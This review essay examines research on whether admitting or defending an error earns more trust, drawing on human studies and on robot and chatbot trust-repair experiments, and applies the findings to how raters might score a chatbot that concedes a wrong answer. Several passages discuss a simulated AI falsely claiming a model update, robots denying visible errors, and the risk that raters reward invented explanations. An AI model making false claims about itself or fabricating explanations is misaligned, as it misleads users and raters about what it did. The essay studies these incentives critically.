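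The evidence on professors is weaker. According to Fickman, students gave higher ratings for warmth, competence and teaching to professors whom they saw as more willing to admit being wrong. Both the ratings and the perceived willingness are students' impressions, so a student who already likes a professor may simply assume that she would admit a mistake. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust* (2025) has a firmer design. It reports five preregistered studies with 2,034 people, in which describing a scientist as intellectually humble raised both trust in the scientist and belief in the research. But a general description of someone as humble doesn't reveal a particular error that could lower trust.

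The psychologist Adam Fetterman worked on the Facebook experiments, the studies of politicians and professors, and both sets of experiments on scientists' admissions. Much of that work used similar materials, so it provides less independent support than the same number of unrelated studies would. Experiments by two other teams, John and colleagues and Altenmüller and colleagues, had results in the same direction, which makes it less likely that a shared quirk of method explains the findings.

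### When changing one's mind looks weak

An older experiment found the opposite. As John and colleagues describe it, Robert Cialdini, Sanford Braver and Stephen Lewis (1974) had observers watch someone try to change another person's opinion on a matter of taste, where there was no correct answer. Observers thought the people who resisted were more intelligent than those who gave in. John and colleagues suggest that without a right answer, the conversation looked like a contest of wits, which the person who gave in had lost.

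John and colleagues ran an experiment with 645 people to find out whether the kind of question explained the difference. Participants read about someone who said whether capital punishment deterred crime, was contradicted, and then either changed position or didn't. In the factual version, the person had to answer from the available evidence and was contradicted by a research study. In the opinion version, the person gave a personal opinion and was contradicted by another participant's vote in a poll.

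| Average rating | Fact: changed position | Fact: kept position | Opinion: changed position | Opinion: kept position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good judgment | 4.72 | 3.81 | 3.74 | 4.60 |
| Intelligence | 4.29 | 3.93 | 3.65 | 4.53 |
| Likability | 4.32 | 4.01 | 4.03 | 4.40 |

Every rating except confidence reversed between the two versions. Confidence didn't depend on the kind of question, and people who changed their position scored 3.17 on it, while people who kept theirs scored 5.65.

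However, the experiment changed both the question, from fact to opinion, and the contradiction, from a study to one stranger's vote. Someone who abandons a view because a single stranger disagrees might look weak-minded even on a question of fact. We can't tell from the results which change mattered more, and the difference is important for chatbots. In the Lagerlöf exchange, the question is factual, which favours conceding. But if the user names Lagerlöf without giving a source, the contradiction is only one person's word, which favoured standing firm in the opinion version.

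A rater who looks up the answer will see the concession as a response to the truth, but one who doesn't may think the model gave in as soon as somebody objected. In that second case, the two possible explanations lead to opposite judgments. Giving a reason for the change, such as the dates of the two prizes, would probably help the model, because the rater could then attribute the change to something other than the user's insistence. Participant A did much the same in the reworded Facebook post.

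Raters also won't always agree on which questions are factual. Who first won the prize is clearly a factual question, but whether a novel is "one of the most important" of its century is not. Many requests to chatbots fall in between, such as which of two software libraries is better for a project. A user can be right to object to the model's answer to such a question, and the rater can still see it as a matter of taste. Going by the capital punishment results, the model would then seem somewhat less intelligent if it backed down.

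Reactions to public figures who change their minds are similarly uneven. John and colleagues contrast John Kerry, whose change of position on the Iraq War arguably cost him the 2004 US presidential election, with Supreme Court Justice Anthony Kennedy, whom many people praised for changing his. They suggest that presenting a change as an "evolution", or as a response to evidence, might reduce the loss of apparent confidence. But they limit this suggestion to factual issues, citing work by Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017) on leaders who change their minds about moral ones. People might therefore judge a chatbot much more harshly for reversing its moral advice after a challenge than for correcting a date.

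### Why people refuse anyway

If admitting an error usually makes a better impression, it is odd that so many people refuse to do it. About three-quarters refused in the pitch competition, and the Facebook researchers cite a diary study in which 43% of people who had a chance to admit being wrong didn't. One might infer that people know from experience that admitting an error has bad consequences.

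To test that idea, John and colleagues asked 198 people why indigenous families in Chile had refused a power company's offers for their land, and then showed them a statement from a local resident that contradicted their answer. Participants imagined either changing or keeping their answer, and predicted how a stranger would rate their intelligence and confidence. They correctly expected to look more intelligent and less confident if they changed it. In a companion study, 191 other people rated someone who had either changed or kept their answer.

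| | Predicted effect of changing | Observers' actual response |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | +0.65 | +1.36 |
| Confidence | −1.10 | −0.93 |

People expected admitting an error to raise apparent intelligence only about half as much as it did, and they slightly overestimated how much it would lower apparent confidence. These misjudgments would make refusing look somewhat more attractive than it is, but they don't explain why anyone would refuse when intelligence was what counted, since people still expected admitting the error to make someone look more intelligent.

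John and colleagues attribute this to embarrassment. In a final study, 816 people faced the same choice for real and were told that their bonus would depend on strangers' ratings of either their judgment or their confidence. The type of rating made no detectable difference to how many backed down. Privacy had a small effect, with 56.3% changing their answer when only one stranger would see the decision, compared with 50.6% when twenty would.

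People's reluctance to admit mistakes is therefore poor evidence of what onlookers prefer or what raters will reward. Embarrassment may also affect how far the results carry over to machines. In the experiment on judges and politicians, onlookers thought that candidates who backed down felt more embarrassed than those who didn't (4.42 against 3.79 for judges, and 4.84 against 3.75 for politicians). If people get credit for admitting a mistake partly because it is hard, a chatbot might get less, because many raters will assume that conceding is easy for it. But onlookers also can't attribute a chatbot's refusal to wounded pride, so it may look more like a malfunction than stubbornness. Experiments on apologies by machines are a better guide to these effects than studies of people.

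### What the onlookers already knew

In nearly all of these experiments, the onlookers knew or strongly suspected that the person was wrong before they rated anyone. In the pitch experiment, participants were told outright that the moderator had found a mistake. In the experiment on judges and politicians, participants watched a video of a local woman contradicting the candidate, which 93% of 99 people in a pretest accepted as good evidence. The scientists in the replication scenario were shown a convincing failed replication. Refusing to admit the error could hide little from these onlookers, so the experiments measure the conduct effect and leave out the disclosure effect almost entirely.

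The pitch experiment still bears on the threshold in the simple model. When every rater knows about the error ($q=1$), a concession with a corrected answer beats a defence by $b+d+v$. The entrepreneur who backed down corrected his forecast, so the gap of 1.5 points is an estimate of that sum, half the three points that the invented values gave.

Suppose the other invented values stay the same, with a believed answer scoring 6 and a known wrong answer 3. We don't know how much of the 1.5 points is a reward for admitting and correcting the error and how much is a penalty for refusing. Conceding scores higher only if the share of raters who would have caught the error by themselves is above some threshold. That threshold would be $(3-1.5)/3$, or 0.5, if the 1.5 points were all reward, and $3/(3+1.5)$, or about 0.67, if they were all penalty. The invented values put the threshold for a corrected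 concession at 0.25, which now looks optimistic. If Altenmüller and colleagues are right that a lack of self-criticism hurts more than self-criticism helps, the true figure would be closer to 0.67. These figures are a rough guide at best, because they treat support for an entrepreneur as if it were approval of a reply.

The Facebook argument came closest to leaving onlookers in doubt. In a pilot, about 50 people read the argument without its final post, and 70.59% thought Participant B was correct. Nearly three in ten sided with the person who was wrong, even though the researchers had written the exchange to favour B. The question forced a choice between the two, so if everyone who was unsure guessed at random, only about 41% were convinced that B was right, and half of the remaining 59% picked B by chance.

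These two figures fall on either side of the threshold. With the invented values, a defence scores about 3.2 if 71% of raters recognise the error and about 4.4 if 41% do, while a concession without a corrected answer scores 4 in both cases. Participant A earned a better reputation by admitting the mistake, even though the admission must have revealed it to some readers who had believed him. Part of the reason may be that the readers were rating A as a person and had no stake in the food additive. Someone who had asked A for the facts and was scoring the answer would probably have minded the error more.

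## Does an apology or a denial restore more trust after a machine's error?

Machines may not get the credit that people get for admitting a mistake. Research on trust repair, meaning attempts to win back trust after an error, has tested this directly. Typically a robot or AI adviser makes a mistake, then apologises or denies it, and participants report how much they trust it. Apologies mostly restore more trust than denials, though the gap is smaller than in the pitch experiment, and one robot experiment found no reliable gap. Nearly all of these studies measure trust in a system, so applying their results to approval of a single reply is an inference.

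### Failures of competence and failures of integrity

The theory behind most of these experiments comes from studies of people. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) compared two responses to an accusation. An apology accepts responsibility and expresses regret, which confirms guilt but also suggests that the person will try not to do it again. A denial may earn the benefit of the doubt, but it gives no sign that anything will change. This is close to the trade-off between the disclosure effect and the conduct effect for a model.

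Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results about whether an apology or a denial works better. Kim and colleagues cite one in which a candidate accused of sexual or financial misconduct won more votes by denying it than by apologising, and another in which victims of harm thought better of a culprit who apologised. They proposed that the better response depends on whether the accusation concerns competence, meaning the skills a job requires, or integrity, meaning principles such as honesty.

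People weigh evidence of competence and honesty differently. They discount one poor performance because skilled people sometimes perform badly, but treat one excellent performance as strong evidence of skill. They give little weight to honest behaviour because dishonest people often behave honestly when it suits them, but treat one theft as strong evidence of dishonesty because most people assume that honest people never steal. In Kim and colleagues' example, one home run makes someone a home run hitter despite later strikeouts, and one theft from a company makes someone an embezzler despite years of good behaviour. Someone who apologises for incompetence therefore admits something that people tend to discount, whereas someone who apologises for dishonesty admits something that people hold against them for a long time.

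In two studies, trust recovered better when people accused of a failure of competence apologised and when people accused of a failure of integrity denied it. If later evidence pointed to guilt, those who had apologised ended up more trusted than those who had denied the accusation. If it pointed to innocence, the reverse was true.

*Sorry, It Was My Fault* (Zhang, 2021), a master's thesis on trust in robots, summarises the research that followed. In the original scenario, participants played a manager hiring a tax accountant and watched a recorded interview with a candidate who had done something wrong. In a later study by the same group, candidates who would neither confirm nor deny the accusation did worse than those who gave the better response for that kind of failure. A model that hedges or changes the subject when challenged does something similar. Other teams have not always found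 that the better response depends on the kind of failure. Buyers on eBay believed a plain apology more than a denial for both kinds, and in a study of privacy breaches, apology worked better than denial in every case.

### Which kind of failure is a wrong answer?

A model that wrongly names Grazia Deledda as the first woman to win the Nobel Prize in Literature seems to have failed in competence rather than integrity. Fuoli et al. describe an integrity failure as one in which someone is accused of deliberately abusing another person's trust for personal gain, and a model has no obvious gain from naming the wrong novelist. Zhang adds that people attribute fewer intentions to machines than to humans, so they should rarely see an ordinary malfunction as dishonest. By Kim and colleagues' account, the model should therefore restore more trust by admitting the error than by denying it.

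Defending a wrong answer may change how a rater sees the error. If the user has named Selma Lagerlöf and the model still insists on Deledda, a rater who knows that Lagerlöf is correct has to explain why. Perhaps the model doesn't know any better, which would be a second failure of competence, but the rater may also suspect that it is covering up a mistake, which would be a failure of integrity. People can judge a machine's integrity when its words suggest a motive. Zhang describes an experiment by Sebo and colleagues in which a robot broke trust and said either "Oh no! I hit the wrong button" or "Yes! You're immobilized". As with people, an apology worked better after the apparent accident and a denial worked better after the apparently deliberate act.

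If defending a wrong answer looks dishonest, a late concession may recover less trust than an immediate one. A model that defends Deledda twice and then concedes has to admit the wrong answer and both defences. Kurt Dirks, one of Kim's co-authors, explains in Washington University's *Removing the shadow of suspicion* that breaches of integrity are hard to repair because people weigh the bad act more heavily than any later repentance. Applying that to a chatbot that concedes late is a guess, but it fits the results of the robot experiments.

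### Robots whose mistakes are in plain view

Zhang showed university students videos of NAO, a small humanoid robot, acting as a healthcare assistant and answering questions about a prescription. The robot gave a relevant but wrong answer, did something irrelevant, or failed to respond, and the person in the video immediately pointed out the error. The robot then apologised and blamed itself, apologised and blamed something else, denied responsibility, or made no attempt to repair trust. Each student watched three videos, which gave 743 usable observations. Zhang measured trust in the robot's competence on an 11-point scale and trust in its integrity on a 7-point scale.

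| Robot's response | Competence-based trust (out of 11) | Integrity-based trust (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Apology, blaming itself | 7.69 | 4.71 |
| Apology, blaming something else | 7.60 | 4.53 |
| No repair | 7.56 | 4.64 |
| Denial | 7.27 | 4.25 |

These averages come from separate comparisons with slightly different statistical adjustments, so small gaps between them mean little. The clearest result is that denial lowered integrity-based trust by 0.39 points compared with no repair. Competence-based trust fell by 0.29 points on a longer scale, a drop that could easily be due to chance. So the students thought the denying robot was less honest, but not clearly less able. This is the best evidence in these experiments that denying an error can make people see a failure of competence as one of integrity. It isn't conclusive, because the two trust scores were correlated (0.54) and the students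 may not have fully separated the two qualities.

The apologies did hardly better than silence. In the simple model, this would mean a real penalty for defending a known error ($d$) and almost no credit for conceding it ($b$), which favours concession less than real credit and almost no penalty would. Altenmüller and colleagues' work on self-critical researchers suggested the same.

Of the three kinds of failure, a relevant but wrong answer damaged integrity-based trust the most. That trust averaged 4.35 after such an answer and 4.71 after the robot failed to respond. Zhang suggests that relevant but wrong answers are harder to catch, so people feel fooled when they find out. Naming Deledda is a mistake of this kind, since she did win the prize, though not first. Apology also helped most after this kind of failure. A robot that blamed itself scored 0.60 points higher on integrity-based trust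 and 0.81 points higher on competence-based trust than one that denied the error. After a failure to respond, neither gap was significant. But in a formal test, how well each response worked did not differ reliably between the kinds of failure, so the pattern is only suggestive.

Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having the Right Attitude*, found much less. Their 100 online participants worked in a virtual warehouse with a robot that fetched ten boxes, and they checked each box's serial number against a screen. The robot got the third, sixth and ninth boxes wrong. In one group it then said, "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time." In another it said, "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong." Other groups heard an explanation or a promise to do better, and one heard nothing.

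Each error lowered trust by about a point compared with a robot that made none. What the robot said next made no significant difference to trust after any of the three errors. The denial was very close to persistence, since the robot insisted that its box was correct while the screen showed otherwise, yet Esterwood and Robert detected no penalty for it.

The conflict with Zhang has several plausible explanations. Esterwood and Robert had only 20 people in each group, and comparing two groups of that size usually detects only differences approaching a full standard deviation. Zhang's penalty for denial was a little over a third of a standard deviation. Esterwood and Robert also used a three-question measure of overall trust, which may have missed damage to the robot's perceived honesty, the only aspect of trust on which Zhang found a clear penalty. The warehouse robot's denial included an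 excuse that might have been true, because a label or a database can be wrong, but there is no equivalent excuse for getting the first female laureate wrong. The robot's error also had little consequence for participants, who lost no points for rejecting a wrong box.

Some of the variation may come from differences between participants. After the second error, promises worked better among people who liked the idea of working with robots, and denials worked better among those who didn't. This pattern did not appear after the first or third error, so it may be due to chance. In a larger run of the same warehouse task, with 400 people in five groups of 80, apologies and denials both worked better among people who had earlier credited the robot with more capacity for feelings and other conscious experiences. How much intention they credited it with made no detectable difference. If chatbots are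 similar, an apology may do little to restore the trust of a rater who regards the model as ordinary software.

Earlier robot experiments were no more consistent. Esterwood and Robert counted three in which apologies repaired trust, three in which they didn't and one in which they made things worse. For denials, they found one success, one failure and one study in which denial didn't repair competence-based trust and harmed integrity-based trust, much as in Zhang's thesis. They nonetheless described a growing consensus that apologies beat denials. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews apologies by AI systems more generally, and its 2025 journal version also reports inconsistencies across the field.

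### An adviser that is wrong eight times in ten

*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) studied a task closer to asking a chatbot for facts. Its 300 participants looked at pictures of shapes or animals, saw an AI's label for each one and judged whether it was accurate. Some pictures were familiar, such as a circle or a cat, and others were obscure animals or shapes the researchers had invented. Participants judged the labels almost perfectly for familiar shapes but were right only about half the time for unfamiliar ones, no better than guessing.

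The AI was a simulation with a fixed script. It got eight of the first ten pictures right, two of the next ten and eight of the last ten. Between the second and third sets, each of four groups saw a different message, which was an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better or an announcement that the AI's underlying model had been updated. A fifth group saw no message. There were two picture tasks, with 30 people in each combination of task and group.

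Participants then rated their trust out of 7. The table shows how much each message raised or lowered that rating compared with the group that saw no message, calculated from the published comparisons.

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

Trust was significantly higher after an apology than after a denial in both tasks, by 0.55 and 0.60 points. But neither response differed significantly from saying nothing, so Pareek and colleagues' conclusion that denial backfired rests partly on its ranking last in both tasks and partly on participants' comments. One participant, who had seen the errors, found the AI's insistence that it was correct deceptive. Another asked who was to blame if the AI wasn't. Like Zhang's scores, these comments suggest that people took the denial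 as evidence about the AI's honesty.

Apology's advantage over denial here was split almost evenly between a gain from apologising and a loss from denying, each about 0.29 points averaged over the two tasks. If the 1.5-point gap in the pitch experiment also split evenly between credit and penalty, the threshold in the simple model would be $(3-0.75)/(3+0.75)$, or 0.6. If the gap were nearly all penalty, as in Zhang's results, the threshold would be closer to 0.67.

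The model update message did best and raised trust above its starting level, though the model had not changed. Pareek and colleagues displayed the message, paused for six seconds to make it convincing, and then ran the same script as for everyone else. The message probably worked because it addressed a doubt that an apology leaves open, which is whether the machine can improve. Zhang notes a common belief that machines are less able to change than people, which makes their promises hard to believe, and a new model is a believable reason for improvement. Participants then saw the AI do better, which seemed to confirm the update. A chatbot can't truthfully claim to have been updated mid-conversation, so a rater who rewarded the claim would be rewarding a falsehood.

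Participants also used the answers they could check to judge the others. The odds that they accepted a label for an unfamiliar picture were about 1.6 times higher when the AI had correctly named the familiar picture just before it. Defending an obvious mistake could therefore make a model somewhat less credible on harder questions later in the same conversation.

### Blaming someone else

A model can also admit the error but deny that it was to blame. Mahmood, Fung and colleagues (*Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, 2022) tested this with 37 mostly young participants, who ordered groceries and other items from five simulated voice assistants. Each assistant confused two items whose names sound alike, such as a hair bow and an archery bow, and found the right item on its second attempt. Four then apologised, seriously or jokingly, and either took the blame or said that the engineering team must have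 made an error in the previous night's update. The fifth said only, "Let's try that again."

The assistant that apologised seriously and took the blame did best. Participants rated its intelligence 4.22 out of 5, compared with 3.61 for the one that apologised seriously but blamed the engineers. They also liked it more than the assistant that didn't apologise (4.26 against 3.81). But they were more willing to use the assistant that didn't apologise again than the serious one that blamed the engineers (3.81 against 3.24). Mahmood and colleagues concluded that not apologising is better than apologising badly, though only this last comparison supports that.

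This seems to contradict the success of the model update message, since both messages mention a software update. Pareek's message described an improvement still to come, which may explain the difference. Mahmood's assistants had already corrected the order, so blaming the engineers had no practical use and came across as an excuse. Zhang found no significant difference between apologies that blamed the robot and those that blamed something else, perhaps because the robot still accepted part of the responsibility. None of these blame-shifting replies maintained the wrong answer, so the results are better evidence of which admissions people resent than of how they judge persistence.

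### When errors repeat

An apology may lose its value if the mistakes continue. Esterwood and Robert expected all their robot's replies to become less effective with each error, because people come to see frequent mistakes as normal behaviour. Their data fit this loosely. Once other factors were taken into account, the robot's choice of reply accounted for about 9% of the variation in lost trust after the first error, 5% after the second and 2% after the third. None of these effects was statistically significant on its own, but a combined analysis showed that the effects of the replies changed over the three errors.

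Esterwood and Robert drew a different conclusion, because people's attitudes to robots mattered only after the second error. They suggest that participants were still deciding how far to trust the robot after the first mistake and were reconsidering after the third. That could be right, but one significant result in groups of 20 is weak evidence for it. In the larger version of the experiment, apologies and denials kept working across all three errors among people who thought the robot had feelings.

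Trust regained through words can also be lost quickly. One of Pareek's participants forgave the AI after it apologised, then lost trust again when it misidentified a cow. *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, a study from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, also shows that trust depends on later performance. Its 68 participants read a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, the third of which was wrong. As a remedy, each participant received confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a chance to give feedback.

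Trust dropped immediately after the wrong answer. It then recovered quickly at first and more slowly later, in much the same way for all three remedies. This comparison can't show whether the remedies all helped or all did nothing. Some participants still expressed distrust long after the model had returned to answering correctly. The perceived reliability of each answer predicted participants' overall trust, so they seem to have been judging the answers more than the remedies.

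None of the remedies the study tested was an apology or a denial, and nobody challenged the model, so the results can't show whether conceding an error works better than defending it. They do suggest that the wording of a concession may affect ratings, which usually cover a single reply, more than it affects long-term trust.

Restoring trust is also not always the right goal. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026) concluded that telling people about a failure, whenever it happens, matters for matching their trust to the system's reliability.

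### Do people judge machines more harshly?

Some research suggests that people respond differently to a machine's errors than to a human's. Zhang cites findings that people notice a machine's errors more readily and that trust in machines can be harder to rebuild. Mahmood and colleagues cite an experiment in which customers found an apology from a human employee more sincere than one from a service robot, and it left them more satisfied. But they also cite evidence that customers hold robots less responsible than human staff for service failures because they think robots have less control over what happens. One study found that people liked a robot that made mistakes more than one that didn't.

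A general prejudice against machines would matter less than it seems to the choice between conceding an error and defending it, because a rater comparing two replies from the same model would be harsh about both. People's views of machines would affect the choice if they changed how much raters reward a concession or penalise a defence. If an apology from a machine sounds scripted, conceding earns less credit. Some of Pareek's participants dismissed the apology because an AI has no feelings, though others saw real regret in it. If people think a machine can't intend to deceive, they also penalise it less for defending an error. Both changes would favour defending the error whenever some raters miss it.

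Judging the mistake itself more harshly would have the same effect. But a chatbot's factual error might not shock people much. Frequent users have seen chatbots get things wrong, and may regard another mistake much as Kim's participants regarded a skilled accountant's bad day.

### Visible errors and doubtful answers

In all these machine experiments, participants could see that something had gone wrong. A serial number didn't match, the person in the video objected, the shopping cart held the wrong kind of bow, or the AI called a rectangle a triangle. Denying a visible error can only make a bad impression worse. These experiments, like those with human onlookers, therefore measure the conduct effect and provide little evidence about raters who can't see the mistake.

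Pareek's figures allow a rough estimate. The run of bad answers lowered trust by about 0.72 points, averaged over the two tasks, which can stand in for the gap between a believed answer and a known wrong one ($H-L$). Apologising raised trust by about 0.29 points and denying lowered it by about 0.29. On those numbers, if the model gave no corrected answer, conceding would beat persisting when more than $(0.72-0.29)/(0.72+0.29)$, or about 43%, of people noticed the error.

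That figure is probably too favourable to conceding, because the rating of one wrong answer should fall much further than trust in a whole system. If the rating fell by 3 points, as in the invented example, and the credit and penalty stayed at 0.29, the threshold would rise to about 82%. Giving a corrected answer would lower the threshold again.

The studies of people are, in one respect, a better guide to doubtful answers. Kim and colleagues assumed that their participants were weighing an unproven accusation, and a user's objection in a chat is similar. Saying "It was Selma Lagerlöf" doesn't prove that the model is wrong, but it makes a rater less sure that the model is right, so the objection has already done some of the damage that a concession would do. When the accusation was of incompetence, apologising still restored more trust than denying, even though an apology confirmed the accusation.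 This is modest evidence that a model can gain by conceding to a rater who only suspects an error. However, the participants were judging a job candidate, not an answer they needed.

Kim and colleagues' finding about later evidence applies to raters who look things up, so these raters reward a model for conceding wrong answers and defending right ones. If a rater reads the reply and then checks the Nobel Prize website, a model that conceded should gain trust and one that defended Deledda should lose it. The same rater would also credit a model that had correctly insisted on Lagerlöf against a mistaken user.

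## Which kinds of concession do people prefer from a chatbot?

A model that takes back its answer about Grazia Deledda can say "I was wrong" and stop, apologise at length, explain the mix-up, or just name the correct winner, Selma Lagerlöf. Researchers have compared several of these versions in chatbots. When the error is factual, people tend to prefer an apology that explains it, and they trust a chatbot more when it corrects itself than when someone else corrects it. These experiments can help estimate how much credit a concession earns and how much the wording changes that credit. They can't show that conceding works better than persisting, because none of them included a chatbot that defended its wrong answer.

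### Plain, explanatory and sympathetic apologies

The preregistered 2025 study of how seriously people take a chatbot's factual errors mainly compared apologies. The researchers analysed the choices of 162 people, who imagined being Alice, a user who had caught a chatbot making a mistake, and chose between two versions of its reply. A rote apology said "I'm sorry" and gave the right answer. An explanatory apology also said what had caused the mistake, and an empathic one acknowledged the trouble it might have caused Alice. How participants ranked the three types depended on the mistake.

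| Mistake | Order of preference | Reliable differences |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error (a booking that ignored the time zone) | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
| Bias (assuming a woman would want to teach) | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic beat each of the others |
| Fabrication (citing a paper that doesn't exist) | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

The researchers also published the percentage of choices that people justified with each reason. Those percentages imply that, across all three mistakes, the explanatory apology won about 60% of the pairs in which it appeared, the empathic one 49% and the rote one 41%. In the Bradley–Terry formula, these rates imply a gap of about 0.5 between the explanatory and rote apologies, so the explanatory one would win roughly 62 in 100 comparisons with the rote one, a clear but not overwhelming preference. This is one of the few results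 in this area that comes from the kind of choice raters make, between two replies to the same conversation.

Every reply in the experiment apologised and gave the corrected answer. Alice accepted the correction each time, so participants never had to wonder whether the chatbot had merely given in to her. The experiment therefore can't show whether people prefer an apology to no apology, or to a defence of the wrong answer. Some participants found the replies too long, and the paper recommends adding a "no-apology" condition to future studies. Mahmood and colleagues' study of voice assistants suggests that comparison could be close, since no apology did better than a poor one on one measure.

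About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation. Of those who chose the rote one, 61% said they liked its brevity. Among people who rejected an explanatory apology, 19% complained of unnecessary information and 12% thought the chatbot was making excuses or shifting the blame. The excuse problem was worst in the bias scenario, where some participants thought the chatbot was justifying its assumption about women by attributing it to stereotypes in its training data. Participants did not agree on which apology was best for the fabricated citation, but they were less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after it than after the factual error.

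Preferences also varied between people. Participants who enjoyed casual conversation with chatbots tended to prefer empathic apologies, and those who didn't tended to prefer rote ones. People who wanted to understand and control a chatbot's behaviour preferred explanations. These effects were small. For example, one extra point on a seven-point scale of enjoying casual conversation with chatbots raised the odds of choosing an empathic apology by about 15%. Still, a developer whose raters differ from its users in these ways could train the model towards a style its users like less.

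### Explanations and corrected answers

Other research gives explanations somewhat weaker support. In a review, Harland and colleagues report a theoretical view that a genuine apology includes an explanation and that trust repair needs one to work well. They find some support for this in experiments with people, but no consensus. In one of those experiments, an explanation seemed to make people suspect less deceit, but limitations of the study prevented a test of statistical significance. If the effect is real, it would matter for a model that concedes late, because a rater may already suspect it of covering up its mistake.

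In *Can "AI" Repair Trust?*, Konopka and Wiesche (2025) had 357 participants use an online shop's customer service chatbot that either misunderstood a request or failed to understand it at all. Depending on the group, the chatbot then apologised, asked the customer a question, explained itself, offered alternatives or made no attempt at repair. Apologies, explanations and alternatives all raised trust compared with no repair, but questions did not. The human-like approaches as a group did about as well as the system-like ones.

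TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair* announces a later article by the same two researchers, based on an experiment with 261 participants. The explanations differed from those the booking chatbot gave. An illustration shows the chatbot listing how strongly individual words had influenced it, such as +0.78 for "jeans" and −0.13 for "cap". Apologies and explanations again restored trust to a similar degree, but significantly more people went on using the chatbot after an explanation. If raters behaved the same way, their scores could miss a benefit that shows up only in what users do next. The two experiments share researchers and a set of repair strategies, so they are not fully independent confirmations.

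A preference for explanations creates a problem when the explanation is false. In the apology experiment, the researchers wrote the chatbot's explanations themselves, so the time-zone story was true within the scenario. A real model generates its explanation the same way it generated the wrong answer, and it may have no reliable access to the cause. "I confused the first woman to win with the second" is plausible in the Deledda case, since Deledda was the second, but it may not describe what happened inside the model, and a rater can't check. Raters who reward such explanations may therefore teach models to invent plausible ones. Pareek's participants similarly rewarded an announcement of an update that never happened.

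The effect of giving the corrected answer is harder to assess. The experiments almost always supply it, so there is no direct estimate of the value of a correction, $v$ in the simple model. The best clue comes from Konopka and Wiesche's first experiment, where offering alternatives, which moves the task forward, raised trust but asking questions did not. In TU Dortmund's illustration, the chatbot asks, "Could you please point out where I made an error?", which hands the work back to the user. A model that says "I was wrong about Deledda, but I don't know who it was" also leaves the user to finish the job, so it may be rated noticeably lower than one that names Lagerlöf. The evidence for this is only indirect, since a question need not contain an admission.

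### Who reveals the error

A chatbot can also admit a mistake before anybody objects. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* tested whether people think better of a chatbot that does this than of one corrected by another source. Participants spent about 15 minutes talking with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and favourite food. Drew then made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, one group heard the correction from Drew, another heard it from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and a third read it on a web page. Participants rated Drew on seven-point scales, and the researchers measured how far belief in the false claim had fallen.

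| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Expert chatbot | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

All three corrections worked about equally well, but participants rated the chatbot, Drew, as more trustworthy and more expert when it made the correction itself. The differences were 0.7 to 0.8 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations. Participants who saw Dr. Kerry, an expert, make the correction rated Dr. Kerry's expertise at 5.59, only slightly higher than others rated Drew's after it corrected itself.

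The error came out in all three groups, so the experiment compares who reveals a mistake and doesn't test revealing it against defending it. The study is a chatbot version of the research on stealing thunder. The paper concludes that self-correction was the only strategy that left Drew's credibility undamaged, but the data don't establish this. The researchers didn't measure Drew's credibility before the correction, and they included no group in which Drew made no mistake or in which the mistake stayed hidden. Drew might have lost credibility in all three groups and lost less by self-correcting.

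The researchers also don't explain what happened to 18 of their participants. They recruited 120 people, 40 to a group, but their main tests compare three groups with 99 residual degrees of freedom, which means 102 people, and the published correlations fit groups of 33, 33 and 36. If the 18 dropped out at random, the loss matters little. If, say, the researchers excluded people who had missed the correction, the remaining sample would be unusually attentive. The results for trustworthiness ($p = 0.021$) and expertise ($p = 0.033$) are weak enough that 18 more people could change them.

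Even so, this experiment estimates the credit for conceding more directly than the pitch experiment does. Drew never defended the spinach claim in any group, so the comparison includes no penalty for refusing. The gap of about 0.8 points in trustworthiness therefore estimates $b+v$, the credit for admitting and correcting the mistake. With the other invented values unchanged, conceding with a corrected answer wins when more than $(3-0.8)/(3+1)$, or 55%, of raters would have spotted the error, up from 25% with the original values. Like the earlier estimates, this one is rough.

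The 55% may be too high for a model that concedes only after a user objects. Drew volunteered its correction and probably got part of its credit for doing so. When the user names Lagerlöf, the user has already done Dr. Kerry's job, and the model can only confirm the answer. If other models behave like the small ones that Yang and Jia tested, they will seldom take back a wrong answer unprompted, and so will seldom earn that credit.

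Two further experiments support this but don't settle the question. Konopka and Wiesche found that repairs the chatbot carried out itself worked better than repairs that needed the user's help. Klein and colleagues had people build LEGO cars with instructions from an assistant based on a language model. Participants trusted the assistant more when it told them about its mistakes than when it made no attempt at repair, and early messages tended to work better than late ones. Mistakes in a building task soon become visible, though, so the assistant could hide little. If early admission also helps in conversation, a model that concedes at the first objection should do better than one that defends its answer for two more turns.

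Drew's friendliness had mixed effects. Participants who had told Drew more about themselves changed their beliefs more, but only when Drew delivered the correction (a correlation of 0.38, against roughly zero in the other two groups). Each group had about 33 people, so that difference needs replicating. Friendliness could also backfire. One participant who heard the correction from Dr. Kerry decided that Drew had been "super friendly" to cover up a lie. Paid raters who score a single transcript have no such relationship with the model, so neither effect is likely to be strong among them.

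### Small slips and wrong answers

Researchers sometimes cite the idea that a chatbot can gain from making a mistake and fixing it. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* cites an experiment in *Imperfectly Human* (Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch, 2024) as showing that agents who correct their errors seem more humanlike and capable than agents who make none, though the errors in that experiment were typos.

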